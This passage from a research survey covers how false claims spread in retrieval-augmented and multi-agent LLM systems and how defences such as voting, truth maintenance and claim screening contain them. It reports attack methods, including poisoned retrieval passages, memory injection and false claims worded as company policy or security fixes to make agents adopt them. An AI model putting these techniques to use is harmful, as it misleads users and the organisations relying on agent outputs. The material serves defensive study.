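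*InceptionRAG* (2026) concerns falsehoods that the model has to infer. In its example, one document says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympics, and another says that the same team won the 2018 World Cup. Neither says that Argentina won the World Cup (France did), but a model that combines them will reach that conclusion. A filter that checks each document for the false answer won't find it, and tracing the answer to its source requires both documents.

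### Planted claims on the live web

The experiments above used test collections or a company's internal graph, but false web pages can affect public assistants too. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. It tested them on 15 false claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites that spreads pro-Russian propaganda. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and some chatbots cited the network's pages as sources.

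A citation shows that a planted page reached the chatbot but doesn't prove that the page caused the false answer, because many of the claims had also appeared elsewhere. NewsGuard also worded some prompts as if the false claim were true and used others to request an article promoting it, so the overall rate reflects the effects of both the prompts and the web pages.

The audit recorded whether chatbots repeated a claim, debunked it or declined to answer, but not whether they drew further inferences from it. One claim was that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. To test an inference, an auditor could have asked whether Ukraine blocks any American social networks, without mentioning Truth Social or the ban.

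## A false claim passed between agents

When agents work as a team, one agent's answer becomes part of the next agent's prompt. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of a team that writes financial reports. A Researcher agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, but the true figure is $63.1 billion. An Analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, and a Writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption. A Reviewer then approves the report because it is internally consistent and the Reviewer has no company filings to check it against.

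An agent that receives an error may pass it on or correct it. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a third outcome, in which an agent receives a correct answer and replaces it with a wrong one. Making agents more suspicious of each other could therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error took a median of five recorded hops to produce a visible symptom. It usually began as a false belief in the task record, passed to another agent in a message, and then led to an action.

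### The adoption model

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a false claim between agents much as epidemiologists model an infection. An agent has adopted a claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Unlike reach, adoption includes agents that only repeat the claim. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it doesn't count. Other studies have got this wrong, and *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes one such study, of a team of travel-planning agents.

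The model has two parameters. Transmission, β, is the probability that an agent holding the claim gets a given reader to adopt it in one round of messages. Recovery, δ, is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, for whatever reason. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim at round t.

1. Agent j holds the claim with probability sⱼ(t), so it passes the claim to agent i with probability βsⱼ(t) and fails to with probability 1 − βsⱼ(t).
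2. If these attempts are independent, the probability that all of agent i's sources fail is the product of those terms. The probability that at least one succeeds is fᵢ(t) = 1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ(t)).
3. Agent i holds the claim in the next round if it had the claim and kept it, or lacked it and picked it up. This gives sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))fᵢ(t).
4. Early on, all the probabilities are small, so their products are negligible. Then fᵢ(t) is roughly β times the sum of the sources' probabilities, and 1 − sᵢ(t) is roughly 1. For the whole team, s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]s(t), where I is the identity matrix and A is a matrix with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 elsewhere.

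Applying A repeatedly eventually multiplies the probabilities by about the same factor each time, and this factor is the spectral radius of A, ρ(A). The probabilities therefore change by a factor of about (1 − δ) + βρ(A) per round, so they grow when βρ(A) > δ.

In a star of five agents, a hub exchanges messages with four workers who don't read each other. If the hub's probability of holding the claim is 2x and each worker's is x, the hub's four sources add up to 4x and each worker's single source is 2x. Both values are doubled, so ρ(A) is 2. In a mesh, all five agents read each other. If each holds the claim with probability x, each agent's four sources add up to 4x, so ρ(A) is 4.

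If β is 0.15 and δ is 0.4, then βρ(A) is 0.3 in the star and 0.6 in the mesh. The claim's prevalence falls by about 10% a round in the star and rises by about 20% a round in the mesh, although the agents are equally credulous in both.

Step 2 is the weakest assumption. If three agents repeat a claim from the same document, the model counts three separate chances to persuade the reader, even though there is only one piece of evidence. The model relies on the value of β to capture whether real agents respond to the repetition or to the evidence.

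### A chain with no threshold

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials of each arrangement. Coverage is the share of agents that have adopted the claim. The values of ρ(A) below follow from the connections listed in their appendix.

| Arrangement | ρ(A) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
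| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Chain with some links back | 0 to 1.73, depending on a random draw | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |

The result for the one-way chain contradicts the growth condition. The paper calls this arrangement "layered", but the appendix defines it as agent 0 writing to agent 1, agent 1 to agent 2, and so on, with no other links. No route leads back to an earlier agent, so applying A five times gives zero, and ρ(A) is zero. The condition for spread then becomes 0 > 0.005, which is false, so the claim should not spread, but it reached 92% of the agents.

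ρ(A) describes growth that can continue indefinitely, which requires a loop, but a claim can cross a short chain without one. If each agent adopts the claim from the agent before it with probability 0.96, average coverage across the five agents is 92%, even though no agent influences more than one other. The equation in step 3 allows for this. The mistake is using the long-run growth rate to judge a process that ends after four hand-offs. For a one-way pipeline, the chance of repair at each hand-off and the number of hand-offs are more useful than the threshold.

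The fits are also a lenient test of the model. They adjust two parameters to match four points on a curve, and they start every agent at the average coverage observed after the first round, so they don't test whether the model can reproduce spread from a single agent. The trials spread a random codeword, which is neither true nor false, so agents had no reason to reject it. The trials were therefore unlikely to show repair, and the fitted δ is close to zero in every arrangement.

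With δ that low, almost any team with a loop meets the condition. When the researchers fitted the model to logs of real attacks, its predictions were typically off by about 17 percentage points. With the paper's claim-screening layer on, agents arranged in a star still met the condition for growth, but coverage ended at 18%. The condition is a reasonable guide to which arrangements give a claim more routes to spread, but the evidence doesn't show that it can predict how far a particular false claim will go.

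### Where the claim enters

The same researchers then planted an actual falsehood, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in teams of three or four agents built with six popular software frameworks. In five of them (MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL), every agent adopted the claim in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. Several of the teams included an agent whose job was to review the others' work.

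In the chains, the claim passed from one agent to the next. In the stars, it spread to all the workers at once after reaching the hub. In the meshes, it reached every agent within three steps.

In the two star frameworks, the researchers also compared a claim that started at the hub with one that started at a worker, or leaf.

| Framework | Infection rate from the hub | Infection rate from a leaf |
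|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

The adoption model predicts a difference in this direction but a much smaller one. In a star of four agents, it gives a claim at the hub only 1.73 times the early weight of a claim at a leaf, whereas the measured ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. The model uses the same β for every message, but in a real team, workers receive the hub's messages as assignments, while the hub receives theirs as results to assess. A claim therefore probably spreads more easily from the hub to a worker than from a worker to the hub.

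The agents may never have used some of the leaf claims. One infected agent out of four would make the rate 25%, and both leaf figures are lower. If the rate is a share of agents, as in the other tests, the worker that received the tracer often failed to use it. LangGraph's supervisor decides which worker acts next, so it may not have called that worker.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a newer model. The model combines each agent's measured response to errors along the connections the team actually used. Its predictions depend on those connections, where the error enters, and which agent's output the team selects.

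### Instructions and messages

The tracer in these tests was in an agent's system-level instructions, the text that defines its job. Developers train models to obey such text, so full adoption may reflect obedience more than a failure to check a teammate's claim. The result is still relevant to accidents, because a company can easily leave an outdated notice in an agent's instructions. It is much weaker evidence of how agents treat a false statement in an ordinary message.

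Xie and colleagues tested messages separately, using data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge tasks. They inserted one false claim per run and counted the attack as successful if the final product contained or relied on the claim. The table gives the range across the three kinds of task, with 60 runs for each combination of task, framework and wording.

| Wording of the false claim | CrewAI | The other five frameworks |
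|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 0% to 3.3% | Under 12% in nearly every case, 46.7% in one |
| Presented as company policy or as verified by an administrator | 31.7% to 51.7% | 85% to 100% |
| Presented as a fix for a security threat | 33.3% to 46.7% | 76.7% to 100% |

The agents were connected the same way in every row, so ρ(A) was also the same. Rewording the claim made it go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding, a far larger effect than any difference between chains, stars and meshes. The agents could evidently ignore a false claim, and mostly did when only its content supported it, but they accepted it when it looked like something they were supposed to follow. DeepSeek-R1 similarly followed a user's wrong equations until the prompt told it to correct them.

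An agent can accept a false claim from another agent even when it has the evidence to correct it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined single hand-offs in which the receiver had such evidence. In some of the written reasoning, the receiver cited the correct evidence and then adopted the sender's conclusion anyway. Its errors also shifted towards the specific wrong answer in the message, as one would expect if the message caused those errors rather than just confusing the receiver.

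The researchers also argue that a false claim becomes harder to remove as a team builds on it. That is plausible, but they measured how many rounds of false output occurred before someone intervened. This number rose from 1.0 for a correction at step 2 to 3.9 for one at step 6, but it would rise with later corrections even if those corrections worked perfectly.

### From a number to a conclusion

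Singh and Pawar studied how a false claim changes form as agents work on it. Using 140 questions about companies' financial filings, they altered 346 numbers in the output of one agent, the Researcher, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The Analyst agent then turned the numbers into growth rates and ratios, the Writer turned those into prose, and the Reviewer edited the prose.

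With no checks, the wrong numbers appeared in 92.2% of cases after the Analyst, 65.9% after the Writer and 60.7% in the final report, after the Reviewer. Most of the drop occurred at the Writer's step. It is better described as omission than repair, because a Writer summarising a page of figures leaves many of them out. A growth rate calculated from a wrong number can stay in the report after the number itself has gone, so 60.7% probably understates how many reports the errors affected.

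The paper's best-known figures are escape probabilities of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% at the three hand-offs. Each is the share of planted errors that a number-matching program missed when it compared an agent's output with the true figures, not the chance that the agent passes an error on. The program used the same method each time, so the rise seems to show that errors become very hard to catch once they are in prose.

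Much of the rise, however, comes from how the paper calculates the rates. It divides by all 346 planted errors at every hand-off, including those no longer in the text. Earlier corrections and omissions had left only about a quarter of the wrong numbers by the time the Writer finished, so the third check could not have caught more than that. Dividing by the errors still present gives a smaller rise.

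| Form of the claim when checked | Missed, as published | Missed among errors still present |
|---|---|---|
| Raw number | 24.6% | about 22% |
| Derived value | 48.3% | about 26% |
| Prose | 89.3% | about 57% |

Errors in prose were still the hardest to catch, but a calculation that used a wrong number was barely harder to catch than the wrong number itself.

The paper also multiplies the three published rates to predict that 10.6% of errors will get past all three checks. The actual share was 23.1%, because when the program missed an error once, it usually missed it again. Only 16.2% of errors were still in the final report, presumably because agents left out some of the missed numbers.

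The wrong numbers also became harder for a reader without the filings to notice. GPT-4o, working only from the text, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the Researcher's output and 50.9% in the final report. Part of this decline must also come from omission, since GPT-4o could not flag a number the Writer had dropped.

Checking at every hand-off cut the false claim's survival rate from 60.7% to 16.2%, while checking only the final report left it at 58.4%. This comparison exaggerates the value of early checks, because the final check could detect errors but not correct them. Sending the report back for revision might have worked much better. In about a third of the cases the early checks caught, the next agent removed the wrong number without replacing it, which left a gap in the report.

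### A sequence that reduced errors

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that passing an answer between models could make it more reliable. They had sequences of two or three models write and revise answers on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. In the three-model sequences, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

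The two measures can move together because the score combines a model's judgement with how closely each statement resembles a list of reference facts, rather than simply measuring the share of false statements. Deleting an unusual but true detail can therefore improve the score while making the answer less informative.

The researchers tracked individual claims from one answer to the next. They classed 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 11.4% as deleted, 21.3% as false and unchanged, and 7.3% as made worse. In another 3.8%, the reviser spoiled or removed something true.

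The order of the models explains part of the improvement. The published averages show that GPT-5.3 wrote all the first answers and Llama 3 70B all the third ones, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of revising from the effect of changing models. A further test covered all six orders. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it wrote first. Seeing earlier answers therefore seems to account for a drop of 0.08 or 0.09, a little over half the original improvement. Accuracy stayed at about 0.79 in those two orders, so the small loss of accuracy may have come from Llama rather than from revision.

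### When agents filter errors and when they amplify them

The financial team and the revising models differed most in what the later agents could check claims against. A model revising an answer about photosynthesis could draw on its training, the original question and every earlier answer. The financial Reviewer received only the Writer's report, on figures that few models would have memorized, so it had little other information for correcting an error.

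The origin of the error matters too. Models made the mistakes about photosynthesis themselves, and a different model has a fair chance of not making the same ones. In the other experiments, researchers planted the error, sometimes in wording chosen to make agents accept it.

In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading each other's answers between rounds. Without interference, the share of false claims in the last round was 0.94 times that in the first. When one agent injected false claims at the start, the ratio rose to 1.28. The ratio was highest, at 1.45, when the program that checked the agents' claims favoured false ones.

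The growth was worse in networks with more connections or with hubs. Under attack, the ratio was 1.18 in a ring, 1.37 when every agent read every other, and 1.45 when a few agents had most of the connections. This matches the adoption model's prediction that extra routes and hubs help a claim spread.

The study's exact numbers deserve little weight because its tables contain conflicting figures. One table gives the ratio without interference as 0.94, and another gives it as 1.00. The ring's estimated reproduction number, the average number of further false claims that each false claim produces, is 0.86. A value below 1 should mean that false claims die out, but the same table shows them growing. The directions of the effects are more reliable because they are consistent across the tables.

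Using more capable models may not solve the problem. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that larger models write more persuasive justifications, which their teammates defer to. This is compatible with the finding that larger models recover better from a false step in their own reasoning, since a model may be good at spotting an isolated mistake and still give way to a confident argument from several teammates.

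Keeping agents apart stops one agent's false claim from reaching the others, but it also stops them from correcting each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found no error correction among agents that worked independently. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites error-amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. Independent agents exchange no messages, so none of their extra errors were passed from one agent to another.

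### Shared memory as a carrier

A message normally reaches only the agents working on one task. Many systems also have a shared memory that agents write to and later agents search, and a false claim there can affect tasks that begin weeks later. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that one agent may write a fact and another may then act on it. The second agent may have different permissions and no information about how the first arrived at that fact.

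In the adoption model, a memory acts as a hub that never drops a claim. It can also create a loop among agents whose direct connections don't form one. Suppose the last agent in the one-way chain saves its conclusions, and the first agent reads them when the next task begins. If we treat this as a direct link from the last agent to the first, the chain becomes a ring and ρ(A) rises from 0 to 1. A claim that would have stopped at the end of the chain can now return to the first agent, where it will appear as an established record instead of a teammate's suggestion.

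The effect of a false memory varies greatly between models. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) put false information into agents' memories and then asked multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, networking and machine learning. The false information changed 82 of 1,064 answers, just under 8%. Phi3-14b changed 34.5% of its cybersecurity answers, while GPT-5.4-Mini changed none in cybersecurity or networking and 0.9% in machine learning. A model has its own knowledge of these textbook subjects, but an agent that looks up a customer's address or last month's sales has only its memory to rely on. The low figures therefore may not apply to the information organisations usually keep in memory.

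A memory could accept only claims that pass some test, but false claims can pass the obvious tests. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) examined three: whether sources agree, whether the claim is consistent with what the memory already holds, and whether its source has authority. False claims passed each test and reached the answers of agents that read the memory. Whether the memory accepted a claim depended more on the form of the second source than on whether the claim was true. The ten pages that copied one report posed the same problem, but here the system may have made the copies itself. If one agent saves a false claim and another reads it and saves a paraphrase, the memory appears to contain two sources that agree.

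Agents can also save falsehoods without anyone asking them to. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026) studied agents that run in the background and take part in online social settings. The agents stored what they read there and kept it after losing track of its source. They were especially likely to store a claim when other users seemed to agree with it. The paper compares this to the sleeper effect, in which people may go on believing something after forgetting that it came from an unreliable source.

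*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists "provenance collapse", the loss of a claim's origin, among the main ways that shared memory fails, along with the spread of outdated facts and the survival of contradictory ones. Singh and Pawar recommend checking a claim before an agent saves it, since every later reader may rely on it. However, they did not test a system with memory.

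A falsehood is hard to remove later because agents will have saved conclusions drawn from it. According to *Always-On Agents*, a retraction has to reach every derived copy in every agent that read the original, and studies of shared memory rarely test whether it does. If someone corrects Boeing's costs to $63.1 billion, the 8.3% rise may still be in the Analyst's notes, and a search for the old cost figure will not find it.

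## Designs that contain the spread

Correcting Boeing's costs leaves the 8.3% rise in the Analyst's notes because the system has no record that the rise was derived from those costs. Designers can limit this kind of damage by separating things that language models usually mix together. They can keep facts in a list outside the model's weights, store each conclusion with its reasons, have the model answer from each document separately, or put a checker between agents. Each design relies on something unchecked, and a falsehood that enters there can still spread.

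### A list of facts outside the weights

Zhong and colleagues published a method called MeLLo along with the MQuAKE questions. It leaves the model's weights alone and keeps edited facts as sentences in a searchable list. To answer a multi-hop question, it repeats four steps:

1. The model writes the next sub-question, such as "Which club does Messi play for?"
2. The model gives a tentative answer from its parametric knowledge.
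3. A retriever finds the stored fact closest in meaning to the sub-question.
4. The model judges whether that fact contradicts its answer. If so, it uses the stored fact, and otherwise it keeps its own answer.

The table shows how often models gave the answer that followed from the edited facts, by the number of questions whose edits were active at once. It includes MEMIT, which edits the model's weights, for comparison.

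| Model and method | 1 question | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with MEMIT | 11.8% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| GPT-J with MeLLo | 38.9% | 20.3% | 15.6% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with MeLLo | 52.1% | 35.3% | 31.8% | 30.9% |

MeLLo's scores fall because the right fact is harder to find in a longer list. On real-world updates, GPT-3.5's score fell only from 91.1% to 85.5% when the list held the edits for all 1,868 questions. Each question depends on just one edited fact, and *PokeMQA* counts only 96 different edits in the whole set.

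How the model splits a question also affects whether a false premise spreads. In an example from *DeepEdit*, Wang and colleagues stored two invented facts, that George Orwell died in Bucharest and that Bucharest is in North America, then asked on which continent the writer of *1984* died. With MeLLo, the model named Orwell, asked directly which continent he died on, and answered Europe. The retriever returned the sentence about his death in Bucharest, but the model found no contradiction because Bucharest really is in Europe. If an attacker had planted those facts, the true answer would have looked like resistance to the attack, but the second fact never came up because no sub-question asked where Bucharest was.

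*PokeMQA* assigns the fourth step to two small classifiers instead of the language model. One quickly discards most of the stored facts, and the other compares the few that remain with the sub-question. With GPT-3.5 and one question's edits at a time, this raised accuracy from MeLLo's 57.4% to 67.3%. The gain was larger when every intermediate answer also had to be right, from 28.8% to 56.4%. The two scores differed most for Llama-2-7B with MeLLo, which got 97.7% of the final answers right on real-world updates but only 0.21% of the full chains. The paper attributes this gap to shortcuts in the model's reasoning.

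DeepEdit checks each reasoning step instead of asking sub-questions. The model writes a possible next step, and a retriever adds the stored facts closest to it in meaning as other candidates. A candidate passes only if it repeats no earlier step, follows on from the previous one, conflicts with no stored fact and is relevant to the question. If several pass, DeepEdit gives stored facts priority over the model's own step.

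On the cleaned set of 2,002 questions, with all the edits in the list, GPT-3.5 scored 53.7% with DeepEdit and 25.1% with MeLLo. On 429 harder questions, each with four edited facts, it scored 48.0% with DeepEdit and 1.6% with MeLLo. These figures aren't comparable with PokeMQA's, which count a question as correct if the model answers any of three wordings correctly. DeepEdit needs a capable model, because the model that writes the steps also checks them. GPT-3.5 made the right judgement in over 90% of test cases, and Llama-2-7B in about 80%. Llama scored only 12.9% on the same 2,002 questions.

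Storing facts outside a model's weights has little effect on its answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 questions to which none of the stored facts applied. It answered 55.7% correctly on its own, 54.2% with MeLLo and 55.5% with DeepEdit, two methods that store facts this way.

A stored fact is also easy to withdraw. Once someone deletes the sentence about Messi's club, the model goes back to its own answer the next time a user asks.

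But none of these methods checks whether a stored fact is true. DeepEdit rejects any step that conflicts with its stored facts, so a false entry overrides the model's correct knowledge. Better methods also spread a false entry further, as PokeMQA did in *EditRisk-Bench*. *PokeMQA* acknowledges that this kind of memory is "extremely vulnerable to attacks such as memory injection". Deleting a false entry does not remove saved conclusions that relied on it.

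### Conclusions stored with their reasons

Computer scientists worked on how programs could withdraw conclusions long before language models existed. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), Jon Doyle described a program that records the justifications for each claim. Each justification lists the other claims it depends on. The program marks a claim "in" as long as at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise.

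Suppose an assistant is planning a weekend for someone who wants to see Messi play, and keeps this record:

| Claim | Justification |
|---|---|
| A. Messi plays for Liverpool | A web page |
| B. Liverpool play in the Premier League | The league's website |
| C. Liverpool play at home on Saturday | The fixture list |
| D. The user has a late meeting in Liverpool on Saturday | The user's calendar |
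| E. Messi plays in the Premier League | A and B |
| F. A Premier League subscription will show Messi's matches | E |
| G. The user needs a hotel in Liverpool on Saturday | A and C, or D alone |

If the web page turns out to be wrong, the program marks A as out and looks for claims that depend on it. E has no other justification, so the program marks it as out too, and then F. G loses one justification but keeps the other, so the hotel booking stands. B, C and D don't change.

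A claim goes out when it loses its support, even if it is true. If the assistant had also inferred from A that people around Messi's club speak English, that true claim would go out. The assistant could then derive it again from the fact that Messi plays for Inter Miami.

Doyle's program also did not allow claims to support each other in a circle. The same rule would prevent a shared memory from counting one agent's paraphrase of another agent's claim as a second source.

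Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) describes a program that labels each claim with the sets of starting assumptions that are enough to support it. In the example, E is labeled {A, B}, and G is labeled {A, C} and {D}. To find which claims still have support without A, the program ignores every set that contains A. It can therefore work out what follows with and without A at the same time, which would suit a user asking a hypothetical question about Messi at Liverpool.

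If two assumptions contradict each other, such as that Messi's only club is Liverpool and that his only club is Inter Miami, de Kleer's program records that they can't both be true, but it can't tell which is false. It can also require a lot of computation, because the number of possible sets of assumptions doubles with each new assumption, exceeding a million with 20 assumptions.

Neither system transfers directly to language models. In Doyle's design, a separate problem-solving program supplied a justification with every inference. A language model can write down its reasons, but Garcia's tests with wrong answer lines showed that those reasons may not be what produced its answer. A record built from them would miss some dependencies, so false conclusions would remain after their premise was withdrawn.

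Marking a claim as out may also not be enough if the model can still read it. Wrong equations left in a prompt lowered accuracy even when they were corrected immediately. The system would have to remove the claim and everything derived from it, then rerun the affected steps. Errors in facts from the model's weights are even harder to contain, because the record has no entry for a fact the model used without mentioning it.

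Finally, a truth maintenance system has to recognise a claim when it appears again. Agents often reword claims, as when the Writer turned an 8.3% rise into a sentence about supply chains, and a program that matches claims by meaning will make mistakes.

Some recent systems for agents use parts of the idea. Xie and colleagues keep a "lineage graph" that records which claims support or contradict which others, but their procedure has no step for withdrawing a confirmed claim along with everything that depends on it. They also cite *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), which applies the transaction guarantees of databases to multi-agent planning, for cases such as a cancelled flight that leaves other bookings in conflict. A system can undo a booking more easily than a belief because it has an exact record of the bookings it made.

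### Separate answers, then a vote

A vote among sources can keep a false premise out of the answer even if nobody has identified it, whereas recorded reasons help once someone has. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that uses such a vote and comes with a mathematical guarantee.

RobustRAG normally retrieves ten passages and has the model answer from each one separately, so a false passage can affect only one answer. For multiple-choice questions, it then counts the answers as votes. Suppose an attacker controls one passage, and the other nine produce five votes for Inter Miami, two for Liverpool and two abstentions. Inter Miami leads by three and the attacker can add only one vote, so Inter Miami wins whatever the tenth passage contains. An answer is certain to win whenever its lead among the untouched passages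 is larger than the number of corrupted passages.

Free-text answers are harder to count because different wordings, such as "Inter Miami" and "He plays for Inter Miami", can mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token, so one passage can change a token's total by at most 1.

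On 100 recent-news questions from RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly with the keyword version and 69% with ordinary retrieval when there was no attack. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the keyword version's answer would stay correct whatever an attacker put in one of the ten passages.

The remaining questions had no guarantee, but an attack on them could still fail. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, accuracy was 72%, and the planted answer appeared 15% of the time, compared with 80% for ordinary retrieval. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer. It offered no guarantee for any question when five of the ten passages were corrupted.

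### When a hop has only one source

The guarantee holds only if the sound passages that answer the question outnumber the corrupted ones. Irrelevant passages don't help. With the researchers' settings for short answers, a keyword survives if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers, or in three of them when there are many. If only five passages produce an answer, one appearance is enough, so a word from a single false passage survives.

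Multi-hop questions can easily include a hop that only one page answers. Dozens of pages may name Messi's club, while only one names the company that made the club's first shirts. If that page is wrong, the vote will unanimously pick the wrong company. At the next hop, accurate pages about that company will agree with each other, like the pages about Benjamin Harrison, so the vote will not expose the error.

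Xiang and colleagues tested only one-hop questions. For longer ones, they suggest splitting the question and voting on each part. If each hop independently had a 38% chance of a guarantee, every hop would be guaranteed in 14% of two-hop questions and 5% of three-hop questions. Simple sub-questions might do better than the news questions behind the 38% figure, but the chance of a guarantee for the whole question would still fall with each added hop.

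Later systems change how the documents are compared but still need most of them to be sound. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to find contradictions. It looks for the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, then gives the whole group to the model, which can combine facts from several of them. If groups are the same size, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.

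If the system detects contradictions perfectly, the guarantee holds when fewer than half the documents are false. If its error rate is low enough, the guarantee holds when at most a fifth are false, and the chance of letting a false document through shrinks as the system retrieves more documents. The proof assumes that sound and false documents usually contradict each other, but a sound document that doesn't address the question won't contradict a false one. If only one sound document and one false document address the question, each can form a group of the same size with the same irrelevant documents. Which group the model reads then depends on the search ranking.

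*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to generate an answer from each passage. It forms every possible small group of the retrieved documents, embeds each group, and finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups. It then uses the group at the centre of that cluster. For example, ten documents form 45 pairs. If two documents are poisoned, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority, but if three are poisoned, only 21 are clean.

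In a test with a fifth of the retrieved documents poisoned, PRA-RAG gave the right answer 71% of the time and the planted answer 1% of the time. Its guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because it limits how far false documents can shift an embedding but does not certify that the answer is correct.

*RAGSentinel* (2026) also estimates what the sound majority of documents supports, while *GuardRAG* (2026) removes clusters of documents that look coordinated. *GuardRAG* may therefore miss an attack that uses only a few false documents, which is when voting works best, and it may remove sound documents because they agree with each other.

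### Screening claims between agents

Voting is little help in a team where only one agent has looked up a figure, because the others have no evidence of their own. Xie and colleagues instead check each message before the next agent reads it. Their screening layer works in four stages:

1. A model splits the message into single claims.
2. A program compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. It labels the claim green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them and yellow if neither applies.
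3. Depending on the settings, a verifier checks yellow claims against a knowledge base and relabels those it can settle. The others stay yellow and go out with a warning.
4. If any claim is red, the layer holds the message and returns it to its author with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, it drops the red claim and releases the rest.

The layer has three modes. Speed skips the verifier, Strict sends every yellow claim to the verifier, and Balanced sends only yellow claims from influential agents such as hubs, where a false claim spreads furthest.

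The researchers tested the layer with three agent frameworks and the three wordings of false claims from their attack experiments (plain statements, supposed company policy and supposed security fixes). They compared it with self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it, and with two existing defences: AGrail, which screens whole messages, and a control-flow guard that checks which agent may act next. The table gives averages over all nine combinations.

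| Defence | Runs without infection | Runs with a usable, uninfected result | Tokens per successful run | Seconds per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Screening, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Screening, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Screening, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

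AGrail and the control-flow guard often prevented infection, but they rarely left the team with a usable result. The first column measures only whether infection was prevented, so a defence that stopped all work would score 100% there.

The averages understate the difference between screening and self-reflection because they include plainly stated claims, which agents mostly ignored. Self-reflection prevented infection in about 6% of runs with the two disguised wordings, while screening prevented it in 86% to 93%, depending on the mode. Self-reflection's low rate is unsurprising, since an agent reviewing its own work gets no new evidence.

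Strict mode used about 4.5 times as many tokens per successful run as self-reflection, but that comparison excludes failed runs, which were far more common with self-reflection. If failed runs used about as many tokens as successful ones, each usable result took about 24,000 tokens with Speed (the fastest screening mode), 40,000 with self-reflection and 62,000 with Strict.

Performance varied between frameworks. LangGraph in Speed mode had the lowest result, with 58.3% of runs avoiding infection when the false claim looked like company policy. Strict mode raised this to 85.0%. When the claim looked like a security fix, 76.7% of runs avoided infection in each of the three modes, so the extra checking did not help.

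### Detection without blocking

The researchers also removed parts of the Strict mode to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Runs without infection | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without splitting messages into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| Without labelling and checking | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Without blocking or rollback | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 |

Without blocking, the layer still labelled and checked claims but let the false ones through. It used almost five times as many tokens as an undefended team and prevented almost no infections. Similarly, agents in the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied rarely acted on evidence that contradicted the error, so warnings may help very little if agents don't have to act on them.

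The 40.0% figure has a standard deviation of 49 points, as does any yes-or-no outcome that occurs 40% of the time. Xie and colleagues treat the figure cautiously because of this standard deviation, but it isn't a sign of unusual instability.

The layer's main weakness is its record of confirmed claims. If the verifier wrongly confirms that Boeing's costs were $71.2 billion, a later message with the correct figure, $63.1 billion, contradicts the record. The layer labels the correct message red and sends it back for rewriting. Such mistakes are most likely when the knowledge base has gaps or errors. The researchers built their own knowledge base for the tests, so the results may not carry over to a company whose records are less complete.

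The four designs can be combined. For example, a system could vote on what enters its list of facts, then record which conclusions depend on each entry.

| Design | What it isolates | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
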